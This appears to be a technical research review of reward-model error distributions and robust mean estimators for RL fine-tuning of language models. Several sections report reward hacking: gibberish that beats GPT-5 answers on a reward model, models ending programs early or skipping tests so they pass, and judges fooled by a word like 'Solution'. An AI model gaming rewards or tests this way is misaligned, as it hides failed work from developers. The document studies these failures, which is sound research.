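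*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) reports newer measurements that agree, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much stronger reward model. A small Llama model generated 5,000 completions for each of two partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. A Gaussian curve fitted to the top 20% of scores explained 99.6% and 99.9% of the variation in the quantile plots, although the rest of each distribution was visibly not Gaussian. Plots for nine other partial solutions looked similar. The fit uses about 1,000 points per distribution, most of them only moderately high, so it provides little evidence about scores rarer than one in a few thousand.

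Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise observe that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails in training, they therefore had to create them by raising the absolute value of each score to a power between 6 and 10 and keeping its sign. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, but an eighth power turns a Gaussian tail into a Weibull tail with exponent 1/4. The heavy tails in those runs are therefore not evidence about the reward model itself.

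*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated a tail index for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But it rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a distribution heavy-tailed when many responses score close to the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of a rare, enormous error. The result does show that the upper end of the score distribution varies a lot between prompts, so a finding from a few prompts may not carry over to others.

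All these samples also reach less far into the tail than training, which can score millions of responses. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this limitation for best-of-N sampling. If two reward models differ only in how good their top-scoring fraction δ of responses is, the expected true reward after selection differs by at most Nδ times the range of the true reward. A defect in the top millionth therefore changes the expected true reward by at most 0.01% of that range at N = 100, but can have a large effect at N = 1,000,000. In the paper's simulations, errors from a Student t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, did no visible harm at any N up to 512. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the true reward peaked and then fell as N increased.

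### Errors among high-scoring responses

The error is easier to observe on tasks with checkable answers. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer's score is all error, apart from the prompt's arbitrary offset. Gui and colleagues used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, with 32 responses to each prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared the four highest-scoring responses with the average response.

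In six combinations, the top four answers were correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. They included a Starling 7B reward model, and picking its highest-scored program out of 32 lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. With Nemotron-340B, a far larger model, the drop was 7.6 points. The Starling model's scores had looked light-tailed on general text, yet its errors on programs were common enough to make selection from only 32 worse than random.

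The shape of the score distribution did not predict where limiting N would help on held-out data. Gui and colleagues compared different statistics as predictors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the top scores reached 0.36, with an uncertainty interval that includes chance. The accuracy of the top-scoring responses reached 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy, meaning how often the model scores a correct answer above a wrong one, reached 0.97. Calculating either accuracy requires knowing which answers are correct.

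Gaussian scores are enough to produce such failures if wrong answers have the more variable scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Let correct answers have mean score μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers μw and σw. If μc > μw but σw > σc, selection helps at first and later does harm. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

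n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

If the means differ by one point and σc = 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples for σw = 1.5, about 3,000 for σw = 1.25, and about 270,000 for σw = 1.2. A modest difference in spread can therefore go undetected in any ordinary test and still determine the result of heavy optimisation.

Gui and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with a continuous true reward. When the Gaussian error was most variable for the worst responses, best-of-N selection could do worse than choosing at random. This happened even with proxy rewards that ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly. The result supports Kwa and colleagues, who suspected that light-tailed reward models are overoptimised because their errors depend on response quality, rather than because of a heavy tail.

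### What a search for high scores finds

Samples from the reference policy cannot show how the reward model scores responses too rare to appear among them. If a search finds a response with reference probability q and B points of extra reward, the number to compare with β is the response's gain in points per nat, B / log(1/q).

Kwa and colleagues searched for such a response by adjusting a 133-token sequence over 1,000 steps to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, and its log-probability under the Llama chat model was −1,339.7. They then imagined a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

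0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its mean reward rises by about 0.02. The printed calculation, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), comes to 0.019 instead of the stated 0.0257. The stated figure fits a reference mean of −0.3329, so a minus sign has probably gone missing. The discrepancy hardly matters. For 13.35 nats a policy could restrict itself to the best one in 630,000 of its ordinary responses, which would gain far more.

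On the more generous reading, the sequence yields about 0.002 points per nat. The penalty weight in the DeepSeekMath experiment, 0.04, is twenty times that. But failing to find a large error does not prove that none exists, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger optimisation might find one.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) did find very large errors in the same Skywork reward model whose scores Li and colleagues had found to be Gaussian in the upper tail. The model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Two versions of their attack, TOMPA, produced gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8 points, while reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. The gibberish scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of cases with one version and in all 800 cases with the other. Random tokens averaged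 −3.4, so the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text.

A light score tail on ordinary responses is therefore compatible with errors of more than 20 points elsewhere. Whether ordinary fine-tuning would reach those errors is less clear, because the attack used no KL penalty. The stronger version gained 26 points over the GPT-5 answers. If its text were as improbable per token as the sequence from the Starling search, about 10 nats, a full-length response of 2,048 tokens would add over 20,000 nats of KL divergence and gain only 0.0013 points per nat. The divergence may be lower, because much of the gibberish was repetitive and repetition is easy for language models to predict. At β = 0.04, the exploit would increase the penalized reward if the divergence averaged less than about 0.3 nats per token, but nobody has reported the actual average.

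The successful attacks also left the scores close together. In the stronger version, the lowest-scoring of eight responses to a prompt averaged 42.8 and the highest-scoring averaged 44.5. Scores that would have been outliers under the reference policy had become normal, so a method that looks for outliers among the current policy's responses would find nothing unusual.

Results can differ partway through such a search. Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on the same reward model with a smaller policy and a KL penalty. The average of e^(tU) rose faster with t than it does for a standard Gaussian, which indicates that large scores were more common. The score from a separate reward model first increased and then declined, the usual sign of overoptimisation. They found a smaller excess in the upper tail when they used a penalty that weights large density ratios more heavily.

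This is evidence that optimisation can make a score distribution heavier-tailed than a Gaussian. It does not establish a heavy tail in the strict sense, and the plots include no estimated tail index. A simple mixture could produce similar plots. If some responses contain the exploit and most do not, a few scores lie far above the rest even though each group is tightly clustered. The penalty in this artificial setup also did not measure how improbable the gibberish was as text, so the runs do not show what would happen in ordinary fine-tuning.

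### Were the errors in known cases rare or extreme?

Robust estimators are most promising against errors that are rare and extreme. Few reports of reward hacking state how often the exploit occurred before training, so several entries in this table are inferences from how the exploit works.

| Case | Rare before training? | Extreme in size? |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation of small reward models | Not measured | No sign of it |
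| Looping in a boat-race game | Probably | No |
| Preference for long responses | No | No |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | No | Probably not |
| Cheating on pass/fail tests | Probably, on most problems | Impossible |
| Gibberish scoring above GPT-5 answers | Yes | Yes |

The overoptimisation curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. Its judgements served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they then optimised policies against the proxies. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold reward followed

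d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as tests of particular models, but the shape of their curves is still informative. Gains from a Gaussian reward also grow in proportion to d. A policy exploiting a heavy tail could have gained a huge proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, but the proxy scores in the experiments climbed gradually. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models did not.

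In the boat-race game, an agent received points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Clark and Amodei reported for OpenAI in 2016 that it scored about 20% higher than human players. An untrained agent would rarely complete the loop, but each target in it gave the normal number of points. The error was that the points did not measure whether the agent finished the race.

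Length bias is a common and moderate error. Zhang, Huo and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that reward models often give longer responses higher scores regardless of quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that training on a reward for length alone reproduced most of reinforcement learning's improvement over imitation. Discarding outliers would remove almost none of this error, because every response carries some of it and a policy can exploit it by making all its answers slightly longer.

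The GPT-4o episode seems similar. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Many users like agreement, so this kind of error appears in a large share of conversations. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of the scores, but nothing in its account suggests that a few were enormous.

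### Hacking a reward that can only be pass or fail

Developers often train models for programming with a reward of 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. If the true reward is also 0 or 1, the error can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it has no tail, but models still exploit it.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, described an OpenAI model that learned during training to end a program before all the tests had run, or to make the testing system skip them. The system counted both as success. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied similar tricks in Anthropic's programming environments, such as returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever value the test compares it with. They had first trained the model on documents describing such hacks, which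 made the hacks less rare at the start.

Replacing the tests with a language model as judge does not remove the problem. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cite studies in which adding the word "Solution", or just a colon, led judges to give answers undeserved high scores.

A bounded reward gives no protection here because the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, whether the response solves the problem or cheats. The ratio of cheats to honest solutions therefore stays as it was in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts and cheats once in 1,000. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy passes almost every time, and 99% of its passes are cheats. If the reference policy solves an easier problem half the time and still cheats once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.2%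 of the optimal policy's passes are cheats.

The result of this calculation depends on how common the exploit is relative to honest success, not on the size of the error. Training from samples also introduces luck. Under GRPO, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, the maximum for that group size, and so does a lone exploit. Both score 1, so no estimator that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

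## Robust mean estimators and the guarantees they give

One extreme score can outweigh hundreds of normal ones in an ordinary average. Statisticians have developed several estimators that limit this effect and have proved bounds on how far each estimate can be from the true mean.

### Why the ordinary average is fragile

Suppose an analyst draws n independent values from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and averages them. The expected squared error is σ²/n for every such distribution, heavy-tailed or not, so by this measure the average looks sound. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, looks instead at how large the error can be in an unlucky sample. Let δ be the acceptable probability of failure. If the analyst knows only σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

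|average − μ| ≤ σ/√(nδ).

With n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the limit on the average's error is 1.0. If the data are Gaussian, the average stays within 0.10 of the true mean with the same probability.

Catoni constructs a distribution that comes very close to the Chebyshev limit. For these numbers, it almost always produces 0, but it produces 1,000 and −1,000 on average once each in two million draws, which makes σ equal to 1. About one sample in a thousand then contains an extreme value. The average of that sample is 1 or −1, although the true mean is 0. The central limit theorem helps little because averages from this distribution become roughly Gaussian only after many millions of draws.

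Small values of δ matter when a procedure relies on many averages at once. To be 99% confident in all of 10,000 averages, an analyst needs a δ of about one in a million for each, which makes the Chebyshev limit 31.6.

### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator needs only a finite variance, and takes four steps:

1. Choose the number of blocks, k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up.
2. Split the n draws into k blocks of equal size, m = n/k.
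3. Average each block.
4. Return the median of the k averages.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that this works. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average lies within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median can lie further away only if at least half of the block averages do. The blocks are independent, so the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8), which is no more than δ. Substituting n/k for m gives

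|median-of-means − μ| ≤ σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

The median-of-means error bound depends on the failure probability δ only through its logarithm. With 1,000 draws, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.47, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary average. In Catoni's example, a single draw with value 1,000 changes the mean of only one of the 56 blocks, so the median of the block means remains 0.

No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because different distributions can produce the same sample. For example, two distributions could each have 99.4% of their values at 0, with the rest at 12.95 in one and −12.95 in the other. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0.078 and −0.078. About 1 in 400 samples of 1,000 values contains only zeros, and any estimate from such a sample is wrong by at least 0.078 for one of the two distributions.

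The median is also less precise than an ordinary average when the data are well behaved. With many large blocks and a finite third moment, the variance of the estimate approaches σ²π/(2n), so matching the average's precision takes about 57% more data.

### Trimming and soft truncation

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that splits the sample in half. It uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit, moves any value in the second half that falls outside them to the nearer limit, and then averages the second half. With 1,000 draws and δ = 0.001, the limits are roughly the 48th lowest and 48th highest of the first 500 values. Setting the limits on separate data keeps the proof simple, because it makes them independent of the values in the second half.

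Catoni's estimator reduces the effect of extreme values gradually. The ordinary average is the number y at which the deviations X_i − y add up to zero. Catoni passes each deviation through a function ψ first, and solves

Σ ψ(α(X_i − y)) = 0, with ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so moderate values count as they would in an average. Far from zero, it grows only logarithmically. The parameter α sets where the change happens, and depends on n, σ and δ. The proof uses the fact that e^ψ(x) is never more than 1 + x + x²/2, whose mean exists whenever the variance is finite. The resulting guarantee is

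|estimate − μ| ≤ σ√(2 log(2/δ) / (n − 2 log(2/δ))).

The same guarantee holds for a narrower ψ that equals log 2 for all x above 1. This version has bounded influence, meaning that one observation can change the result by at most a fixed amount, however extreme it is. In the running example α is about 0.12, so all values more than 8.2 standard deviations above the estimate have the same effect. If one draw is 1,000 and the others are 0, the narrow version returns 0.006, the wide version returns 0.07, and the ordinary average is 1.

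The table compares the limits for 1,000 draws with σ = 1, ignoring the rounding of block sizes.

| Estimator | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, any distribution | 0.32 | 1.00 | 31.6 |
| Median-of-means | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Trimmed mean, split-sample variant | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary average, Gaussian data | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

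These guarantees are for the worst-case distribution, and some are loose. The trimmed mean looks poor mainly because the simple proof uses loose constants and analyzes a version that averages only half the data. At δ = 0.01, the ordinary average has a better guarantee than median-of-means. On less contrived data, the gains are also smaller than the right-hand column suggests. In Catoni's experiments with mixtures of two or three Gaussians and samples of 100 to 2,000, the new estimators narrowed confidence intervals by a little over 25%.

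Catoni's estimator has the tightest error guarantees, but it requires the standard deviation σ or an upper bound on it. If no bound is available, Catoni suggests computing an interval for each of a series of assumed variances and taking the midpoint of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. Median-of-means avoids this problem because it doesn't use σ.

All three estimators require a choice of δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no single estimator can reach this kind of accuracy at both moderate and very small δ for every distribution with finite variance. Their proof compares two distributions of counts, one with a low mean and one with a higher mean. When samples from the two have the same total, the data can't be used to tell which distribution each came from. An estimator that is accurate on ordinary samples from the higher-mean distribution must therefore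 be badly wrong on rare samples from the lower-mean one, and the probability of those rare samples exceeds δ when δ is small enough.

The guarantees also require more data than a typical GRPO group contains. For a group of 64 responses and δ = 0.02, median-of-means uses 32 blocks of two and has an error bound of 1.41σ, compared with 0.88σ for the ordinary average and 0.41σ for Catoni's estimator if σ is known. For a group of eight and δ = 0.05, even Catoni's bound is 3.4σ, compared with 1.6σ for the ordinary average. A robust estimator may still help in such small groups, but these theorems do not guarantee it.

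### Averages of vectors

A gradient is a vector with one coordinate for each model parameter, and vectors have no natural order that would define a median. The simplest remedy is to take the median of each coordinate separately. For vectors with d coordinates, median-of-means then has an error of at most √(32 T log(d/δ)/n), where T is the sum of the coordinates' variances. This bound grows with d even if T stays fixed.

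Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, uses the geometric median instead. This estimator again splits the sample into k blocks and averages each, then returns the point with the smallest total distance to the k block averages. The problem is convex, so standard optimisation methods can solve it efficiently. If at most a quarter of the block averages lie further than r from the true mean, the geometric median is within 3r of it, no matter how far away those averages are. If up to 40% lie further than r, the bound rises to 6r, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

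Lugosi and Mendelson give a limit that does not depend on d for a closely related estimator, the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the block averages. It is

4√(T(8 log(1/δ) + 1)/n),

and Minsker's estimator has a similar one. With these constants and δ = 0.001, the new limit is lower than the coordinate-wise one only above about 1.6 billion coordinates. Many language models are larger than that, but the comparison shows that "dimension-free" need not mean more accurate in practice. Both limits are also weaker than what Gaussian data would allow, because they multiply the total variance T by log(1/δ). For Gaussian data, only the variance in the most variable direction is multiplied by this factor. Lugosi and Mendelson designed a tournament between candidate means that achieves the Gaussian form for every distribution with finite variances, though with constants of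 240 and 960.

A method from Catoni and Giulini needs much less computation. It shortens every vector that exceeds a length limit to that limit, then averages all the vectors. Machine-learning engineers call this operation gradient clipping. Because it pulls vectors towards zero, the error depends on how far the true mean is from zero. Centring the data first on a rough robust estimate of the mean removes most of this dependence.

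These estimators work on a stored sample, while training produces data as a stream. The algorithm in *Heavy-tailed Streaming Statistical Estimation* (Tsai, Prasad and colleagues, 2022) keeps only a running estimate. For each new vector, it takes the difference between the vector and the estimate, caps the length of that difference, and adds a fraction of it to the estimate. The fraction shrinks over time. The error after N vectors is of order √(T log(1/δ)/N), plus a term for the starting error that fades faster. The cap has to grow in proportion to √N because a low cap introduces bias that falls only as the cap rises. With a fixed cap, the estimate would eventually stop improving.

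### Heavy tails and false data

All the guarantees so far concern heavy tails, where even the extreme values are real draws from the distribution of interest. Under contamination, some of the data are false, and the aim is to recover the mean of the rest. Peter Huber's 1964 paper *Robust estimation of a location parameter* models contamination as a mixture, in which most values come from the distribution of interest and a small share come from an arbitrary other one. Huber's estimator solves an equation like Catoni's, with a function ψ(x) that equals x up to a threshold and is constant beyond it.

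Catoni warns against confusing the two problems. In classical robust statistics, the analyst assumes that the clean data follow a known type of distribution, often a symmetric one, so they can replace the mean with another measure of the centre. This gives the wrong answer when the clean data are skewed. For example, the Pareto error used earlier, with P(X > t) = t^−3, has a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. Rare values contribute more to the mean when the tail is heavier. In a Pareto distribution with mean 1 and a tail that falls as t^−1.5, values above 100 appear about once in 5,200 draws but contribute nearly 6% of the mean.

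An analyst cannot tell from the sample alone whether extreme values are genuine or corrupted. Suppose a sample contains 990 zeros and 10 tens. The best estimate of the mean is about 0.1 if the tens are genuine and 0 if they are corrupted. A larger sample with the same proportions would not show which is true, so the analyst needs outside information about where the tens came from.

An estimator's breakdown point is the share of false values above which they can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the ordinary average this share is zero, since a single false value can do so. A trimmed mean that drops 5% at each end has a breakdown point of 5%, and the median has one of 50%. Median-of-means breaks down when half of its blocks contain a false value. With 1,000 draws in 56 blocks, 28 false values in separate blocks are enough, or 2.8% of the sample. Using more blocks raises the breakdown point,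 but with one value per block the estimator becomes the median, which is a biased estimate of the mean when the data are skewed.

Catoni's estimator has a breakdown point of 50% with the narrow ψ and zero with the wide ψ, whose logarithm never stops growing. The zero can be misleadingly pessimistic, since in the running example a single false value would have to exceed 10^27 to move the wide version's estimate by one standard deviation. A high breakdown point can also give false reassurance. If 10% of the values are false and enormous, the narrow version moves by about 0.63 standard deviations, while the median of Gaussian data moves by 0.14. Catoni deliberately sets the truncation higher than would be advisable for contaminated Gaussian data, to keep more of the genuine extreme values. The trimmed mean combines the advantages better, since Lugosi and Mendelson proved separately that it also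 withstands adversarial contamination.

### Choosing between actions with heavy-tailed rewards

A bandit problem is a simple test of whether better estimates lead to better decisions. In each of n rounds, an agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Its regret is the expected total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. A common strategy gives each arm an index, equal to its estimated mean plus a margin for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest index. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, replace the ordinary average in this index with a robust estimate. For an arm sampled s times by round t, the index is

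robust estimate + v^(1/(1+ε)) × (c log(t²)/s)^(ε/(1+ε)).

Here v is a bound on the moment of order 1 + ε, the average of |X − μ|^(1+ε), and c is a constant that depends on the estimator. This moment is the variance when ε = 1, and choosing ε below 1 allows the variance to be infinite. The estimator's failure probability is t^−2, so the required confidence rises with each round.

If Δ is the gap between an arm's mean reward and the best arm's, the regret due to that arm grows in proportion to

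(v/Δ)^(1/ε) × log n.

With finite variance, this regret bound has the same order as the best possible bound for bounded rewards. Earlier work using ordinary averages obtained regret that grows as a power of n rather than logarithmically. When the variance is infinite, regret still grows logarithmically, but small gaps between mean rewards increase it much more. The table shows how quickly the guarantees worsen, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

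| Highest moment known to be finite | Data needed to halve an estimate's error | Cost factor (1/Δ)^(1/ε) for a gap of 0.1 | Growth of regret if gaps can be arbitrarily small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 4 times as much | 10 | n^0.5 |
| Order 1.5 | 8 times as much | 100 | n^0.67 |
| Order 1.25 | 32 times as much | 10,000 | n^0.8 |

Bubeck and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid this deterioration. In their example, for rewards with a finite moment of order 1.5 and arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, one arm gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8% and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.4%. Both give zero otherwise. The arms differ only in how often they give the rare reward, so an agent has to observe it many times to tell them apart, and discarding it as an outlier would make the arms look identical.

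The simplest of Bubeck and colleagues' estimators drops rewards whose absolute value exceeds a threshold that rises with each observation. It needs little memory, but adding a constant to all rewards can change which arm the agent picks, which is a serious drawback for reward-model scores because they have no fixed zero. Median-of-means is unaffected by such a shift. Catoni's estimator gives the best constants, but it must store every past reward, and its original guarantee requires finite variance. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends that guarantee to distributions with a finite moment of order between 1 and 2. For vectors, *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) shows that the geometric median-of-means has the same rate as in the table.

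Fine-tuning on single responses resembles a contextual bandit, in which the best action depends on context that the agent receives at the start of each round. Here, the prompt is the context and the response is the action. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) applies Catoni's estimator in this setting and also uses it to estimate how noisy the rewards are.

### Learning from logged data

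Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of actions and rewards that an earlier policy produced. In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2023) adapt median-of-means to this setting. They split the log into K parts and use an existing algorithm on each part to fit a value function, which predicts the total future reward after taking a given action in a given situation. In each situation, their policy picks the action whose K predictions have the highest median, or the highest value at a quantile below the median. Using the lower quantile penalises actions on which the predictions disagree, as they often do when the log contains few examples of an action.

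Their error bounds depend on n and δ in the same way as the median-of-means bound for a simple average. For the version that reweights logged rewards, the bound is also multiplied by the largest ratio of how often the new policy would reach a given state and action to how often the old one would. The error can therefore still be large, even though the estimator is robust to extreme rewards, if the log barely covers what the new policy does.

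Zhu and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards of standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Their estimates of a policy's value were 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as those of the non-robust algorithms, measured by root mean squared error. On several harder benchmarks, their learned policies scored 1.3 to 3 times as high. Taking the mean of the K value functions instead of the median did not give these benefits, so the gain came from the median rather than from combining several models.

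Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, avoid splitting the data. They multiply each logged reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's, and combine the results z_1, …, z_n as

(1/λ) log[(1/n) Σ e^(λ z_i)], with λ < 0.

As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. For negative λ, the term e^(λz) vanishes as z grows, so an enormous value has little more effect than a large one. This doesn't protect against very negative values of z, which would dominate the sum, so the theory assumes positive rewards.

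Behnamnia and colleagues tested the estimator on a Pareto distribution with mean 1 and a tail that falls as t^−1.5. With λ = −0.1 and ten draws, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 1.54 for the ordinary average. But its estimates averaged 0.16 too low, and this bias disappears only if λ approaches zero as the sample grows. If λ shrinks at the right rate and the moment of order 1 + ε is finite, the gap between the learned policy and the best available one shrinks at the rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)), as in the bandit results.

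A harder test used 1,000 samples and a reward that grows exponentially with the square of the action. The log-sum-exponential estimator had a mean squared error of 0.67, while a method that capped only the probability ratios had an error of 134. Capping the ratios cannot help much when the rewards are extreme. The closest competitor, which takes a logarithm of each weighted reward separately, had an error of 0.78, which means that much of the benefit does not depend on the log-sum-exponential formula.

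### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for uncorrupted data all assume that the samples are random draws from a distribution whose mean is the quantity being estimated. Most of the proofs also require the draws to be independent. Bubeck and colleagues say that their arguments rely heavily on independence, and they leave dependent rewards as an open question. In reinforcement learning, later samples depend on a policy that earlier samples helped to train, although the responses within one batch can still be independent given the prompts.

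Even independent samples can mislead an estimator if their distribution has the wrong mean. Behnamnia and colleagues also analyse logs in which the observed rewards come from a shifted distribution. Their bound on the policy's shortfall includes a term proportional to the distance between the observed and intended reward distributions, divided by λ². More data does not remove this term at a fixed λ. A larger |λ| reduces it but increases the bias from discounting large values.

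The noise that Zhu and colleagues added in their experiments was independent and averaged zero, so the experiments satisfied the assumption. If every reward for some action had been two points too high, all K value functions would have overrated that action, and so would their median. When any of these estimators is applied to a reward model's scores, it approaches the mean of U, which equals the mean of V only if the errors average to zero over the policy's responses.

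## Why random noise and systematic error need different remedies

Suppose a reward model scores the same response many times. Part of its error may change from one scoring to the next, while the rest stays the same:

X = b(x, y) + e.

Here b(x, y) is the systematic error, which is fixed for each prompt and response, and e is random noise with mean zero, drawn again each time the response is scored. Averaging n scores divides the variance of e by n but leaves b unchanged. The heavy-tailed noise that Zhu, Wan and colleagues added to their control tasks was all e. A deterministic reward model has no e, so its whole error is b.

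The main argument against robust averaging of rewards builds on this difference:

1. A robust estimator of the mean proxy reward gives an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.
2. A reward model gives a response the same wrong score every time, so the error does not average out.
3. Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.
4. The share of such responses therefore passes the estimator's breakdown point.

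If all four premises hold, robust averaging gives protection only early in training. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### Does the estimator target the wrong average?

The first premise holds for median-of-means and Catoni's estimator, which approach the mean of U, including any average error. Other robust estimators, such as the median and the trimmed mean, describe the bulk of the responses instead. If one response in 1,000 earns 1,000 undeserved points, the mean of U is one point above the mean of V, while a trimmed mean is hardly affected. Trimming is a poor way to estimate the mean proxy reward because it is biased, but the same bias can make it a good way to estimate the mean true reward if the overrated responses are both rare and far from the rest, and only then. Length bias, flattery and cheating on pass/fail tests each meet at most one of these conditions.

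A good estimate of the average score is also not enough to stop reward hacking. If the scores in a group are 0, 1, 2 and 103, using the median instead of the mean as the baseline raises the last response's lead over the baseline from 76.5 to 101.5 points. The method therefore has to limit the weight of that response as well.

### Does the error average out?

The reward model's error b can behave like noise even when it is fixed for each response. A policy rarely writes exactly the same long response twice. If b varied between responses without any pattern, the errors would largely cancel in the gradient, because the policy could not learn which responses to favour.

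Errors tied to a recognisable feature do not cancel as random noise does, and reward models have many of them. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and a hacked one. Individual models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but several did worse than chance on particular kinds of hack. In the hedge-stripping category, one model preferred the good response in only 21% of pairs and another in 40%. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that empty openings, such as the word "Solution", fool language-model judges across datasets, prompt formats and model families. The problem was discovered when a training run collapsed.

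Random labelling errors can also become systematic errors in the reward model before policy training begins. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped randomly chosen preference labels and fitted reward models to the resulting data. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to one half, the correlation between a response's length and its score grew from 0.16 to 0.39. Although the swaps were random, the resulting reward model consistently favours long responses.

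### How quickly an overrated response spreads

A low average error offers little protection against an optimiser. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes this point about simulators used to train agents. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

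Suppose, as an idealisation, that each update multiplies the probability of every response by e^(ηU), where U is the response's score and η is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a hack scores Δ points more than ordinary responses, each update multiplies its odds by e^(ηΔ). With η = 0.03 and a gap of 10 points, the factor is e^0.3, or about 1.35. A hack that begins at one in a million then reaches even odds after about 46 updates (log(1,000,000)/0.3).

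Median-of-means fails well before that, because a single hack contaminates a whole block. If a share s of the responses are hacks, a block of 100 contains no hacks with probability (1 − s)^100. This probability falls below one half at s = 0.7%, so above that share most blocks contain a hack.

| Estimator | Share of hacks at which it breaks down | Updates to reach that share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | any | 0 |
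| Median-of-means, blocks of 100 | 0.7% | about 30 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% cut from each end | 5% | about 36 |
| Median | 50% | about 46 |

Because the share of corrupted samples grows exponentially, an estimator with a much higher breakdown point fails only a little later. The median tolerates about 70 times the share that median-of-means does, but lasts only 16 updates longer.

The calculation assumes that all hacks have the same score gap and that each update follows the exact average over responses, but real training works from samples. With 1,000 responses per update, a hack with a one-in-a-million probability appears about once in 1,000 updates, so many hacks may never start to spread. A hack that begins at one in 1,000 appears about once per update, and at the same rate of growth it reaches even odds in 23 updates. Networks also generalise, so rewarding slightly padded answers can make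 heavily padded ones more likely before any are sampled.

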